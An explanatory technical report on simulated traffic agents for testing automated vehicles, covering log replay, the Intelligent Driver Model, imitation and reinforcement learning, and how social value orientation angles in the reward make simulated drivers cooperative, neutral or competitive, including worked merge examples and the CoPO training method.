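# Social attributes in reinforcement-learned traffic agents: cooperative, neutral and competitive simulated drivers

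## What are learned traffic agents, and what are their social attributes?

A traffic agent is a simulated road user, usually a car, that chooses its own actions. Engineers surround an automated vehicle with such agents when they train or test it. Older agents follow rules written by a programmer, while a learned agent learns to drive from data or practice. Its social attribute is the weight its training gives to how other drivers fare, which is positive for a cooperative agent, negative for a competitive one and zero for a neutral one.

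A car at the end of a motorway on-ramp has to join a dense lane moving at 36 km/h, and it can only get in comfortably if someone in that lane slows down. The driver behind the gap could ease off, hold speed, or close the gap. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that traffic law forbids a collision but leaves open how drivers cooperate or compete to create gaps. The driver's choice depends partly on speed, distance and driving style, meaning habits such as how closely a person follows. But two drivers with the same speed, gap and habits can still act differently, because one of them cares whether the merging car gets in.

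Anyone who simulates that ramp has to decide how each car in the lane answers the same question. The answer matters because so much testing now happens on computers. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe simulation as a cheap, safe and controlled way to test an automated vehicle under many conditions, and the conditions that matter most for safety are rare on real roads. Regulators rely on simulation too. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The proposal called for validation in virtual tests, on tracks and on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Manufacturers must also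 ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). A simulator is unlikely to be credible at a busy on-ramp unless the other drivers in it behave realistically.

### Log replay, IDM and imitation

Researchers call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle and its decision-making part the planner. The other vehicles are the background traffic, and there are three older ways to move them.

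Log replay is the simplest way to simulate background traffic. Sensor-equipped cars record real traffic, and the simulator moves each background car along the path its real counterpart took, so every movement was made by a human driver. But the replayed cars do not react when the ego vehicle does something the recording car did not. Suppose the human driver waited at the end of the ramp, and the planner under test goes two seconds earlier. The replayed car in the main lane keeps to its recorded path and drives into the ego vehicle, although any real driver would have braked. The tester cannot tell from the crash whether the planner made a mistake.

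The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which dates from 2000, does react. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, proposed it to explain the jams they saw in data from German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration from a few quantities:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s\* / s)²]

s\* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed on an empty road, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. The desired gap s\* is a standstill distance s₀, plus a time headway T multiplied by the speed, plus an extra margin when the car is catching up. The maximum acceleration is a, and the comfortable braking rate is b. The car speeds up towards v₀, more gently as it gets closer to that speed, and brakes as the actual gap shrinks relative to the desired one. Treiber and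 colleagues used v₀ = 120 km/h, T = 1.6 seconds, a = 0.73 m/s², b = 1.67 m/s² and δ = 4. With these values, and changing only T from place to place, they qualitatively reproduced the main kinds of jam, and their simulated cars did not crash.

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) covers only a single lane, without lane changes, which is a serious limitation at an on-ramp. A car on the ramp does not appear in the formula until it enters the lane. An IDM car in the 36 km/h lane settles at about 16 metres plus the standstill distance behind its leader. If a car merges at the same speed and halves that gap, the squared term quadruples and the formula gives braking of about 2.2 m/s², which is harder than the comfortable rate. An IDM car therefore never makes room for a merging car unless a programmer adds a separate rule; it only reacts once the car is in front. A tester can raise the time headway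 T to make it follow at a greater distance, but it will leave the same gap whether or not anyone is waiting to merge.

The third approach is to imitate recorded drivers. Its basic form, behaviour cloning, trains a neural network on thousands or millions of recorded situations to reduce the average difference between its action and the one the human took. The resulting agent responds to its surroundings, but Rahmani and colleagues name two weaknesses. The first is covariate shift, in which a small error puts the agent in a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings, where its next error is likely to be larger, and the errors compound. The second is that recordings show what drivers did in the traffic they met, but not what they would have done had the ego vehicle acted differently. An imitation agent can therefore match the statistics of real traffic and still respond implausibly to a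 planner that pushes in.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared the three approaches directly. The researchers replaced the IDM cars in nuPlan, a widely used planner benchmark made from recorded drives, with agents controlled by a generative model trained on recordings. They ran eight-second simulations, all with the same planner. IDM cars never left the road and collided with each other least, in 0.17% of cases. But they collided with the ego vehicle in 2.33% of cases, compared with 1.45% for the learned agents. Peng and colleagues attributed this to IDM reacting only to the car ahead. IDM traffic was also less varied, and its distribution of times to collision was about four times as far from the recorded one as that of the learned agents (a divergence of 0.0615 compared with 0.0149).

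Log replay did better in this comparison than its reputation suggests, with an ego-vehicle collision rate of 1.53%. This is probably because a planner seldom strays far from the recorded drive within eight seconds, so the replayed cars' inability to react rarely affects the result. The realism scores reward resemblance to recordings, so they are of little use for judging the early merge that no recorded driver attempted. The simulator also used learned agents only for the cars most involved with the ego vehicle and moved the rest by log replay.

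All three methods also lack a control for how considerate a driver is. Some imitation agents take a "personality" as an extra input, but Rahmani and colleagues note that it is often unclear which value produces which behaviour.

### Learning to drive from reward

Reinforcement learning does not need recordings of drivers. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as its own speed and the positions of nearby cars, and picks an action, such as a change of speed or steering angle. The simulator then moves the world forward and returns a reward, a single number that, for driving, is typically raised by progress towards the destination and lowered by a crash, leaving the lane or harsh braking. The policy is the function that turns observations into actions. It is now almost always a neural network, which training adjusts to increase the total reward.

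What training maximises is the discounted return, the expected value of

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent looks. At ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. At γ = 0.9 it counts for practically nothing, and an agent would learn no behaviour whose benefit arrives that late.

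Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common training algorithm. It runs the current policy to gather experience, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those actions more probable. It also limits how far each update can move the policy from the version that gathered the experience, so that one misleading batch does not undo what the agent has learned.

Reinforcement learning is attractive for traffic simulation because the agent learns through practice. During training it meets thousands of cars that cut in early, crashes into some of them, and loses reward for it. Rahmani and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as inherently closed-loop because the agent always learns from the consequences of its own actions. The drawbacks are that it needs millions of interactions and that somebody has to write the reward. Small changes in the reward's weights can produce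 qualitatively different driving. Rahmani and colleagues also observe that most such work trains the ego vehicle, and much less of it produces varied background traffic.

At an on-ramp, an agent trained only on its own reward lets a merging car in when it expects more reward from doing so, regardless of how much the other car would be delayed. Slowing down loses the agent a little progress, while closing the gap risks the crash penalty, so its choice depends on how large that penalty is.

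### Many learners at once

When only one car learns, the rest of the traffic is a fixed part of its environment. When the background traffic also learns, every car is part of every other car's changing environment. Suppose the cars on a ramp learn that the cars in the lane always brake, so they push in. The cars in the lane lose progress and learn to brake later, and pushing in starts to cause crashes. Each agent's best policy depends on what the others currently do, which keeps changing as they learn. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it can make training oscillate instead of settling.

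In self-play, a common approach, the other cars in the scene run copies of the policy being trained or saved earlier versions of it. The other cars are then always about as good as the learner, so the task gets harder as the policy improves. Rahmani and colleagues cite large-scale self-play work in which the policies handled partners unlike any present in training.

It is usually combined with parameter sharing, in which all the cars use a single network and each car feeds it its own observation. The cars still act differently because they observe different things, such as a ramp ahead or a gap closing. The network learns from every car's experience, and the method works for any number of cars. Wang and colleagues also describe alternatives in which each agent has its own policy or each group of agents shares one.

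Many researchers also use information during training that the cars will not have when they drive. A second network, the critic, takes the whole scene and every agent's action as input and estimates future reward, which makes learning more stable. After training, each car acts only on its own observations.

These methods make training workable, but they do not determine which driving customs emerge. At a merge, it can be stable for cars in the lane to yield or for cars on the ramp to yield, because once everyone follows one custom, no single driver gains by departing from it. Self-play can settle on either, or on a custom that no human driver would recognise. If all cars share one network and one reward, they will also share the same social disposition, such as being cooperative or competitive.

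### Social value orientation

To give simulated drivers different characters, researchers borrowed social value orientation (SVO) from social psychology. SVO is the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. Psychologists measure it by asking participants to choose among several ways to divide money or points with a stranger. The stranger has no say, so the choice reflects only the participant's own preference. In a game where both players choose, such as the prisoner's dilemma, a person may refuse to cooperate out of either greed or fear that the other player will refuse.

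*Wherefore art thou competitors?* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a question from a widely used test. It has three options: 480 points each, 540 for oneself and 280 for the other, or 480 for oneself and 80 for the other. The 480–480 split has the largest total, and 540–280 is best for oneself. Someone who chooses 480–80 over 540–280 gives up 60 points and gains only a wider lead, 400 points instead of 260.

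Wim Liebrand's ring measure of 1984 turns choices like these into an angle. Draw one's own outcome along the horizontal axis and the other person's along the vertical. The options lie on a circle around the origin, and each of 24 questions offers two neighbouring points. A sample item in UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values*, a business school's guide to the test, sets $14.50 for oneself and a loss of $3.90 for the other against $13.00 and a loss of $7.00. Whoever prefers the second option pays $1.50 to make a stranger $3.10 worse off. If one treats the 24 chosen points as arrows and adds them up, the direction of the sum is the person's SVO, and its length shows how consistently the person chose. Four directions have names:

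| Orientation | Angle | What the choices maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | the other's outcome |
| Prosocial | 45° | the two outcomes added together |
| Individualistic | 0° | one's own outcome |
| Competitive | −45° | one's own outcome minus the other's |

The angle is continuous, so a person's angle can be 20° as well as 0° or 45°. Wang and colleagues trace its use in driving to 2019 work by Schwarting and colleagues, who weighted a driver's own reward by the cosine of the angle and the other's by the sine.

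The ring measure is fairly rough when used on people. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, gave it to 44 people twice, two weeks apart, and 68% fell in the same category both times. The correlation between the angles from the two sessions was 0.60, compared with 0.92 for the slider test the paper introduced. Angles from the two tests are also not interchangeable, since a perfect altruist scores about 61° on the slider and a perfect competitor about −16°.

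Across all their tests, roughly 59% of a small sample of 56 people were classed as prosocial, 35% as individualistic and 3 or 4% as competitive. Liu and colleagues tested 8,021 people in 31 countries and regions and found 13.7% competitors on the three-option test but only 2.7% on the slider, largely because many slider questions offer no purely competitive choice. They also report that altruism hardly ever appears in such experiments. The measured share of competitive people therefore depends a good deal on the test, which makes it uncertain what share of competitive cars would be realistic.

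The angle is also only loosely related to behaviour. When Murphy and colleagues had 100 people play a single prisoner's dilemma, the correlation between SVO and cooperation was only 0.24. That experiment involved money in a laboratory, and whether the same angle describes how people drive is a separate question. For simulated drivers, by contrast, a designer chooses the angle and training builds the behaviour around it.

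An agent with an angle above 0° is a cooperative driver, and one below 0° is competitive. Many papers call an agent at exactly 0° egoistic or selfish, and psychologists would call it individualistic. This report uses "neutral", which is a better word because "selfish" suggests rudeness, and an angle of 0° does not imply that. A neutral driver's reward contains nothing about the car on the ramp, so the driver will make room when a crash would lower its own reward more than the delay would, and close the gap when that gives it a higher reward.

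## How does a reward term make a driver cooperative, neutral or competitive?

To make a neutral driver cooperative or competitive, a designer adds a second term to its reward that depends on how the cars around it are doing, and trains the policy on the total. The usual version takes the angle φ from social value orientation:

training reward = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × others' reward

At 0° the sine is zero, so others' rewards don't count. At 45° both weights are about 0.71, so others' points count as much as the driver's own. At −45° the weights are about 0.71 and −0.71, so the driver gains when it does well and when others do badly.

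Papers differ in the range of angles they use. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) trains automated vehicles with this formula at angles from 0° to 90°, and so does *RACE-SM* (2024), which trains a car to merge from an on-ramp. Both aim to produce vehicles that help the traffic around them, so they leave out the negative, competitive angles. *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (2021) simulates background traffic and uses angles from −90° to 90°. Beyond 90° in either direction, the driver's own reward would have a negative weight, and training would teach it to fail at its own trip.

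The simulator knows every car's reward, so it can compute the total at each training step. The driver itself never sees the others' rewards.

### A typical own reward

MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator, has a fairly standard own reward. According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the default at each step is

own reward = 1.0 × metres of progress + 0.1 × (speed ÷ 80 km/h)

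When the drive ends, the agent instead receives a single reward of +10 for arriving, −5 for crashing into another vehicle or −5 for leaving the road.

This agent avoids crashing mainly because a crash ends the drive. The crash penalty itself equals only five metres of progress. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one metre covered per step, a car that crashes 200 metres before its destination also loses about 90 points of discounted future reward.

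A simpler simulator, highway-env, uses only a speed term and a collision term:

own reward = a × (v − v_min) ÷ (v_max − v_min) − b × collision

Here v is the car's speed, and a and b are weights that the user sets. In *Rewards*, highway-env's developers explain that they do not reward a safe following distance because an agent should learn to keep one anyway, since the car ahead might brake at any time. Neither simulator's reward includes a term for how other cars fare, so an agent trained on either one is neutral.

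### A merge worked through

In the on-ramp example, a driver in the main lane can hold its speed, yield by slowing down, or block by closing the gap. The table uses invented numbers to show how each option changes the discounted rewards of the driver and the merging car, relative to holding speed.

| Option | Driver | Merging car | Total at 45° | Total at 0° | Total at −45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
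| Hold | 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| Yield | −1 | +3 | **+1.41** | −1 | −2.83 |
| Block | −0.5 | −2 | −1.77 | −0.5 | **+1.06** |

The driver takes the option with the highest total. At 45° it yields, because 0.71 × (−1) + 0.71 × 3 ≈ 1.41. At 0° it holds, because both other options would lower its own reward. At −45° it blocks, because it loses only half a point and the merging car's two-point loss now adds to its total. *SocialTraj* (2025), a system that predicts how nearby cars will move, also associates competitive drivers with blocking.

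The same arithmetic gives the angles at which the driver's choice changes. Yielding gives a higher reward than holding when −cos φ + 3 sin φ > 0, which means tan φ > 1/3, or φ above about 18°. Blocking gives a higher reward than holding when −0.5 cos φ − 2 sin φ > 0, which means tan φ < −1/4, or φ below about −14°. Between about −14° and 18°, the driver holds.

The tangent of the angle is the most reward a driver will give up to add one point to someone else's. That maximum is about a third of a point at 18°, one point at 45° and about 5.7 points at 80°. Above 45°, a driver will therefore accept losing more reward than others gain. At 90°, it gives no weight to its own reward, even if it crashes.

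The angle varies continuously, but the driver's choice changes only at certain angles. At this merge, a driver at 10° does the same thing as a neutral driver, even though its weight is cooperative. "Cooperative" describes the weight, and how often the driver gives way depends on the situations it meets.

Timing also affects whether a driver yields, because the driver loses reward immediately while the merging car benefits later. Suppose the +3 is an undiscounted reward that arrives five seconds after the driver slows down, with ten decisions a second. At a discount factor of 0.99, it is worth about 1.8 when the driver decides, and the switching point rises from 18° to 29°. At 0.9, it is worth about 0.015, and only a driver with an angle above 89° would yield. A driver with an angle of 45° and a discount factor of 0.9 would therefore never let this car in.

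A negative weight can also make crashing more attractive. The highway-env developers forbid negative rewards because an agent that expects to keep losing points may prefer to end the drive early by crashing. A competitive term can make rewards negative again. Suppose a driver at −45° has a single neighbour, with MetaDrive's reward values. If both cars move at the same speed, their progress cancels and the driver's total is zero at every step. If the neighbour is faster, the total is negative. If the two cars collide, each receives −5, and the driver's total is 0.71 × (−5) − 0.71 × (−5) = 0. So neither the penalty nor the loss of the remaining trip deters the crash. Below −45°, the collision gives the driver a positive total.

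A competitive driver is supposed to pursue its own goal, but it can lose its incentive to avoid crashing. It can then end up close to an adversarial agent, whose whole purpose is to make one particular vehicle fail, without being designed to. One remedy is to leave the crash penalty out of the others' reward, so that the competitive driver gains from delaying its neighbours but not from hitting them. A negative angle closer to zero also helps.

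### Whose reward counts, and how much

The merge had only one other car. Real traffic has many, so "others' reward" needs a definition. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) defines it only as some function of the other vehicles' individual rewards. The choice of function can change a driver's behaviour as much as the angle does.

One option is to add up the others' rewards, but with ten neighbours the sum can far outweigh the driver's own reward. Suppose a slow car is holding up ten others and could free them by driving off the road. It would lose 95 points, a penalty of 5 plus about 90 points of future progress, and each of the ten would gain 15. At 45°, a driver using the sum compares a loss of 95 with a gain of 150 and leaves the road. With an average, the gain is 15 and the driver stays. Peng, Li and colleagues warn that this kind of self-sacrifice can occur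 when every agent pursues the group's total reward, and they use an average.

If a driver's action affects all its neighbours about equally, summing over n neighbours is equivalent to averaging over them and multiplying tan φ by n. With ten neighbours, a nominal angle of 10° then acts like 60°, and 45° acts like 84°. The driver also becomes more altruistic as traffic gets denser, even though its nominal angle stays the same.

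Averaging has the opposite weakness. When an action helps only one neighbour out of ten, the average shrinks the benefit to a tenth, so the merging car's +3 becomes +0.3 and the driver yields only above 73°. A driver at 45° that yields when the merging car is its only neighbour will hold its speed in heavy traffic, where merging cars most need other drivers to yield.

The table shows how far the switching point for yielding moves when only the definition changes.

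| Definition of others' reward | Worth of yielding | Driver yields above |
|---|---|---|
| Merging car only | +3 | 18° |
| Sum that includes four cars behind, each delayed by 0.5 | +1 | 45° |
| Average over ten cars, nine of them unaffected | +0.3 | 73° |
| Merging car's reward divided by its distance of 10 metres | +0.3 | 73° |

The designer also has to decide which cars are neighbours. Peng, Li and colleagues count those within 10 metres. Their scenes were crowded junctions, car parks and toll plazas with 10 to 40 cars, where a 10-metre radius includes most of the cars that matter. On the motorway from the previous section, an IDM car at 36 km/h stays more than 16 metres behind the car ahead. A driver there would have no neighbours for much of the time, and without neighbours the reward term leaves the driver neutral. A merging car that accelerates away after the driver yields would also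 leave the radius before it gained most of the benefit.

Training each car on the average reward of all the cars in the scene works worse. When Peng, Li and colleagues tried it, 0% of cars reached their destination in each of their five environments. They attribute this to the difficulty of connecting one car's action to an average over everybody. With 40 cars on a roundabout, a car's own success or crash changes the signal by only a fortieth. They also trained cars on their neighbours' average reward alone, equivalent to an angle of 90°. In the car park, 6% of those cars succeeded, compared with 61% of cars trained only on their own reward. At the unsignalled intersection, the neighbours' reward did better, with 67% against 60%. Both tests removed the driver's own reward as a separate term, so they are evidence against the extreme but little evidence about mixtures. Their own method, CoPO,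 mixes a car's own reward with its neighbours' and adjusts the angle during training.

A weight that falls with distance is a gentler alternative to a fixed radius. In *Prediction-aware and Reinforcement Learning based Altruistic Cooperative Driving*, Valiente, Razzaghpour and colleagues (2022) divide the reward of each vehicle that a car perceives by its distance raised to a power λ, then add up the results. With λ = 1, a car 10 metres away counts five times as much as a car 50 metres away, and with λ = 2 it counts 25 times as much. The division also shrinks the whole term by an amount that depends on the unit of distance. With λ = 1 and distance in metres, the merging car's +3 at 10 metres is worth 0.3, as in the table. An angle of 45° therefore represents a different amount of concern in this system than in CoPO, so the two systems' angles are not directly comparable.

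If the reward term depends on who is nearby, the driver can change its reward by moving. When the term sums the neighbours' rewards, a cooperative driver earns more simply by staying close to cars that are doing well. A competitive driver loses reward whenever a successful car is nearby, so it may find it easiest to avoid other cars instead of competing with them. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025) uses a social term that avoids much of this problem by rewarding a vehicle only for how its presence changes what other vehicles earn. That study concerned the choice between two routes. At a merge, the simulator would need extra computation to estimate what each neighbour would have earned without the driver there.

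Some models replace the angle with fixed pairs of weights. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, give each driver one of four characters: altruistic (0, 1), prosocial (1/2, 1/2), egoistic (1, 0) and competitive (1/2, −1/2). The first number multiplies the driver's own reward, and the second multiplies the average reward of adjacent drivers. Their model plans without reinforcement learning, and a neural network then learns to imitate it.

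The pair (1/2, −1/2) points in the same direction as −45° and differs only in scale, so it ranks the options identically, and the competitive driver in the merge still blocks. Scale has no effect on a driver that always takes its best option, but Li and colleagues' drivers choose at random, with the probability of each option proportional to e raised to its total, so better options are more likely. The prosocial driver in the merge yields 68% of the time with weights of 1/2 and 1/2, and 78% with 0.71 and 0.71.

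A less closely related formula rewards an agent for reaching a target split of reward between itself and the group. In *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), which studied games and not driving, an agent's reward falls as the actual split moves away from the one it prefers. An agent that prefers an even split therefore loses reward when others do much better than it does, as well as when they do much worse. Under the standard formula, by contrast, a driver at 45° always gets more reward when others gain more.

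### Preference and driving style

A driver's own reward has weights for speed, comfort, risk and so on, which set its driving style. The angle sets how much others matter. A driver can therefore be selfish and cautious, or considerate and in a hurry.

Li and colleagues separate a driver's personal preferences from its social character more clearly than most. Each driver has three personal weights, for a safe time to collision with the car ahead, for reaching the destination quickly, and for avoiding lane changes and changes of speed. Its social character is set separately. They describe two motorway drivers who care only about avoiding effort and who each meet a merging car. The egoistic driver ignores the merging car and keeps its lane and speed. The prosocial driver may change lanes or slow down, because its reward also includes the merging car's gain.

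Style still affects how often a driver yields, because it determines how much reward the driver loses by yielding. In the merge example, that loss was 1 point. For a patient driver it might be 0.2, which lowers the switching point from 18° to about 4°. For an impatient driver it might be 2, which raises the switching point to 34°. A patient driver at 10° will therefore yield where an impatient driver at 30° will not. Even a neutral driver yields when that is the safer choice for itself. Someone on the ramp who saw a car make room could not tell which of these reasons explained it. Li and colleagues' automated car tries to estimate the other driver's style and character. It starts with every combination of the two equally likely and updates the probabilities as it observes the other car's movements.

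Most current self-play systems vary driving style but leave the social term out of the reward. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Each car earns 0.25 for reaching a waypoint and loses points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and accelerating too hard. Smaller terms reward driving along the lane and near its centre. The simulator draws most of the weights at random for each car. The collision penalty is C × (1 + 0.1 × speed in m/s), where C is between 0 and 1. At 36 km/h, a driver with C = 1 loses 2 points in a crash, equal to the reward for eight waypoints. A driver with C = 0.05 loses 0.1, less than half the reward for one waypoint, and carries on driving, because a collision ends the trip only when C is at least 0.5.

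The weights had a large effect on collisions. Drivers with C below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of pairs would include one by chance. Pairs in which both drivers were that reckless made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. Every car in this traffic is still neutral, because no reward term refers to another car's reward. The most careful drivers were neutral too. When Sisask and colleagues set the weights they had varied to their maximum and staged 63 encounters in which two cars would have collided at constant speed, one car always yielded and there were no collisions.

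Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, give some evidence that caution and consideration differ. They trained one policy that takes ten reward weights as an input, and fixed those weights at three settings to produce aggressive, normal and cautious traffic. Every planner they tested scored lower in cautious traffic than in aggressive traffic, though it should have scored higher if the cautious drivers were also considerate. In the harder set of scenes, a reinforcement-learned planner scored 40 out of 100 in cautious traffic and 46 in aggressive traffic. A planner scores zero when it fails to reach its goal, so slow cars in the way may explain much of the difference.

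Papers often use terms that blur the difference between a driver's attitude to others and its driving style. *TerraTransfer* (2026) randomly resamples the weights on terms such as comfort, speed and lane-keeping for each agent in each episode, and calls the results "driver preferences". *SocialTraj* associates an angle near 0° with aggressive lane-keeping, although that angle describes a neutral driver, and nothing in a neutral driver's reward makes it aggressive.

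Valiente and colleagues give the two attributes to different cars. The automated cars have a preference angle, while the simulated human drivers are conservative, moderate or aggressive according to their settings in IDM and in MOBIL, a rule for changing lanes. MOBIL contains a social preference of its own. Under its rule a car changes lanes when

own gain + p × (gain of the new follower + gain of the old follower) > threshold

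where each gain is a change in acceleration and p is a "politeness" factor. Divide the standard formula by cos φ and it has the same shape, with tan φ in the place of p. A politeness of 1 corresponds to 45°, and a politeness of 0 to a neutral driver. So a rule-based driver can have a social preference as well, although in MOBIL it applies only when the car itself is changing lanes.

### Is one angle enough?

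Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SocialDriveGen*, think that a single angle is too crude because it does not distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about himself or anyone else, from a selfish one, who cares about himself and not about others. It also assumes that a driver weighs everything another driver wants, including a destination he cannot see. They argue that a driver can realistically care only about what he can infer of another driver's safety and comfort.

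Their reward therefore uses two numbers:

reward = λ × (cos φ × own safety and comfort + sin φ × others' safety and comfort) + own task

The task is a goal such as completing a lane change, and it counts only in the driver's own reward. The angle φ works as before but applies only to safety, comfort and ordinary driving rules such as keeping to the lane. λ (unrelated to the distance exponent above) sets how much safety and comfort matter compared with the task. A low λ gives a reckless driver, and a high λ with φ = 0° gives a careful but selfish one.

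The first argument is weaker against reinforcement-learned traffic than against models in which each driver's own reward is fixed. A low weight on collisions is already enough to make a driver reckless, as with Sisask and colleagues' cars, and λ has a similar effect through a single number.

The second argument is a valid objection, but it is overstated for on-ramps, where the merging car's goal is obvious. A learned driver also doesn't need to know its neighbours' goals, because it responds only to what it observes, and training averages over whatever goals its neighbours had. The objection does change the reward for cooperating. Suppose that 2.5 of the merging car's 3 points come from getting into the lane and 0.5 from a smoother and safer merge. If only the 0.5 counts, the angle above which a driver yields rises from 18° to 63°.

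The narrower scope has a seemingly undesirable effect on competitive drivers. Under the standard formula, a competitive driver gains when another car arrives late, but under Tian and colleagues' formula it gains only when the other car is less safe or less comfortable.

Tian and colleagues used this reward to steer a diffusion model rather than to train drivers. The diffusion model turns random noise into trajectories in many small steps. A vision-language model first picks two cars in a recorded scene and proposes a conflict between them, and a language model turns the proposal into a task reward. At each step, the system scores candidate trajectories by the reward and continues from the better ones. The output is a finished set of movements for all the cars in the scene, so unless the diffusion model runs again, those cars are as unresponsive as replayed ones.

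They then varied the two numbers, and measured the share of scenes in which two cars came within four seconds of colliding.

| Setting | Close engagements | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, φ = 0° | 67.3% | 0.37 |
| λ = 1, φ = 45° | 63.6% | 0.48 |
| λ = 1, φ = −45° | 72.7% | 0.31 |
| λ = 0.5, φ = 0° | 65.5% | 0.60 |
| λ = 0.3, φ = 0° | 69.1% | 0.69 |

Tian and colleagues report that close engagements rose by 8% in the competitive setting and fell by 5% in the cooperative one. Both figures are relative, and the 8% rise corresponds to 5.5 percentage points. The changes go in the expected direction, but they are small. Every share they report is a multiple of 1/55, so the test set probably had 55 scenes. In that case, the competitive setting (−45°) added three close engagements and the cooperative setting (45°) removed two. With 55 scenes, the standard error of a single share is about six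 percentage points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

The task reward changed more, and not in the way the merge example would suggest. The cooperative driver did 30% better at its own task than the neutral one, and the competitive driver did 16% worse. A likely explanation is that a driver who avoids conflict completes its lane change more easily, while one who seeks conflict spends effort on it. The formula may also have a small effect. Moving φ from 0° to either 45° or −45° lowers the weight on the driver's own safety and comfort from 1 to 0.71 but leaves the weight on the task at 1, which makes the driver a little more reckless. This happens equally at both angles, so it doesn't explain why the results went in opposite directions.

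Lowering λ had by far the largest effect. It raised the task reward by 62% at λ = 0.5 and by 86% at λ = 0.3, while the number of scenes with close engagements changed by only one in each case. In this experiment, the style setting affected the driver's success at its own task much more than the social setting did.

Two numbers may not be enough either. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) studies social dilemmas in general and combines the weight on others' reward with a separate preference for fairness. An angle cannot represent fairness, because it weights the two rewards the same way however far ahead or behind the other person already is. For example, no value of φ describes the preference of a driver who has just let three cars in and feels that it is now somebody else's turn.

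## How is a population of drivers trained with social preferences?

The social reward term requires choosing an angle for every car in the simulation. Most later work on this problem builds on Coordinated Policy Optimization (CoPO), which Peng, Li and colleagues published in 2021. CoPO uses two nested training loops. The inner loop trains drivers whose angles are drawn from a given distribution, and the outer loop shifts that distribution towards angles that make the traffic as a whole more successful.

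### One policy for many angles

All the cars in CoPO share one neural network. When a car enters the scene, the simulator draws its angle φ from a normal distribution with mean φ_μ and standard deviation φ_σ, and the car keeps that angle until its trip ends. Its training reward at each step follows the formula from the previous section:

r_C = cos φ · r + sin φ · r_N

where r is the car's own reward and r_N, the neighbourhood reward, is the average reward at that step of the cars within 10 metres.

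The network receives the car's speed, heading and steering, its distance to the road edges, directions to its destination, and 72 distance readings like those of a laser scanner. It outputs steering and acceleration. When drivers have different angles, the network also needs the angle as an input, because two cars in the same spot with the same view should act differently if one is at 0° and the other at 60°. A network that takes the driver's preference as an input is called a conditioned policy. After training, a user can enter any angle within the training range and get a neutral or a cooperative driver from the same network. Other reward weights, such as the collision penalty, can be made inputs in the same way.

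A network that does not receive each car's angle φ as an input cannot adapt its driving to that car's reward, so it learns a compromise. For normally distributed angles with mean φ_μ and standard deviation φ_σ (in radians), the average of cos φ is e^(−φ_σ²/2) · cos φ_μ and the average of sin φ is e^(−φ_σ²/2) · sin φ_μ. The ratio of the second average to the first is tan φ_μ, regardless of the spread. Every car therefore drives roughly as if it had the mean angle, and the spread of angles does not make the cars drive differently from one another.

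Peng, Li and colleagues first tried conditioning in a simplified roundabout. They drew each car's angle uniformly from 0° to 90°, fed it to the network, and then tested the trained traffic with every car set to the same angle. The success rate, meaning the share of cars that reached their destinations, peaked at one angle. Finding that angle by hand for every scene would be laborious, so they used the outer loop to find it.

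Liu, Jing and colleagues (2023) write in *TraCo* that the final CoPO drivers also take the learned coefficient as an input, and suspect that this hurts their performance when the number of cars at test time differs from the number in training.

### Scoring one action at any angle

To improve the policy, the inner loop has to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. It uses value functions, which are networks that estimate the discounted future reward from the current situation. CoPO trains one for the car's own reward, V_I, and a separate one for the neighbourhood reward, V_N. The advantage of an action is the reward it brought plus the discounted value of the situation it led to, minus the value estimated beforehand:

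A_I = r + γ · V_I(next) − V_I(now)

A_N = r_N + γ · V_N(next) − V_N(now)

A_C = cos φ · A_I + sin φ · A_N

Here γ is the discount factor, which CoPO sets to 0.99, and A_C is the combined advantage that drives the training.

Suppose a car eases off to let another one in. Its own reward is 0.4 below expectation, and its neighbours' average reward is 0.9 above. For a neutral driver the combined advantage is −0.4, so training makes easing off less common in that situation. At 45° it is +0.35, and easing off becomes more common. The combined advantage changes sign at about 24°.

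With two value functions, the algorithm can score the same recorded action at any angle by changing two multipliers. With a single value function for the blended reward, it would have to relearn the estimates each time the angles changed. Keeping the value functions separate also lets the algorithm compute how the combined advantage changes with the angle, which the outer loop needs.

The inner loop then applies the PPO update, with A_C where an independent learner would use A_I:

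J_C = average of min(ρ · A_C, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_C)

The ratio ρ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. "Clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, for a small ε. If an action had a positive advantage, raising its probability increases J_C only until ρ reaches 1 + ε.

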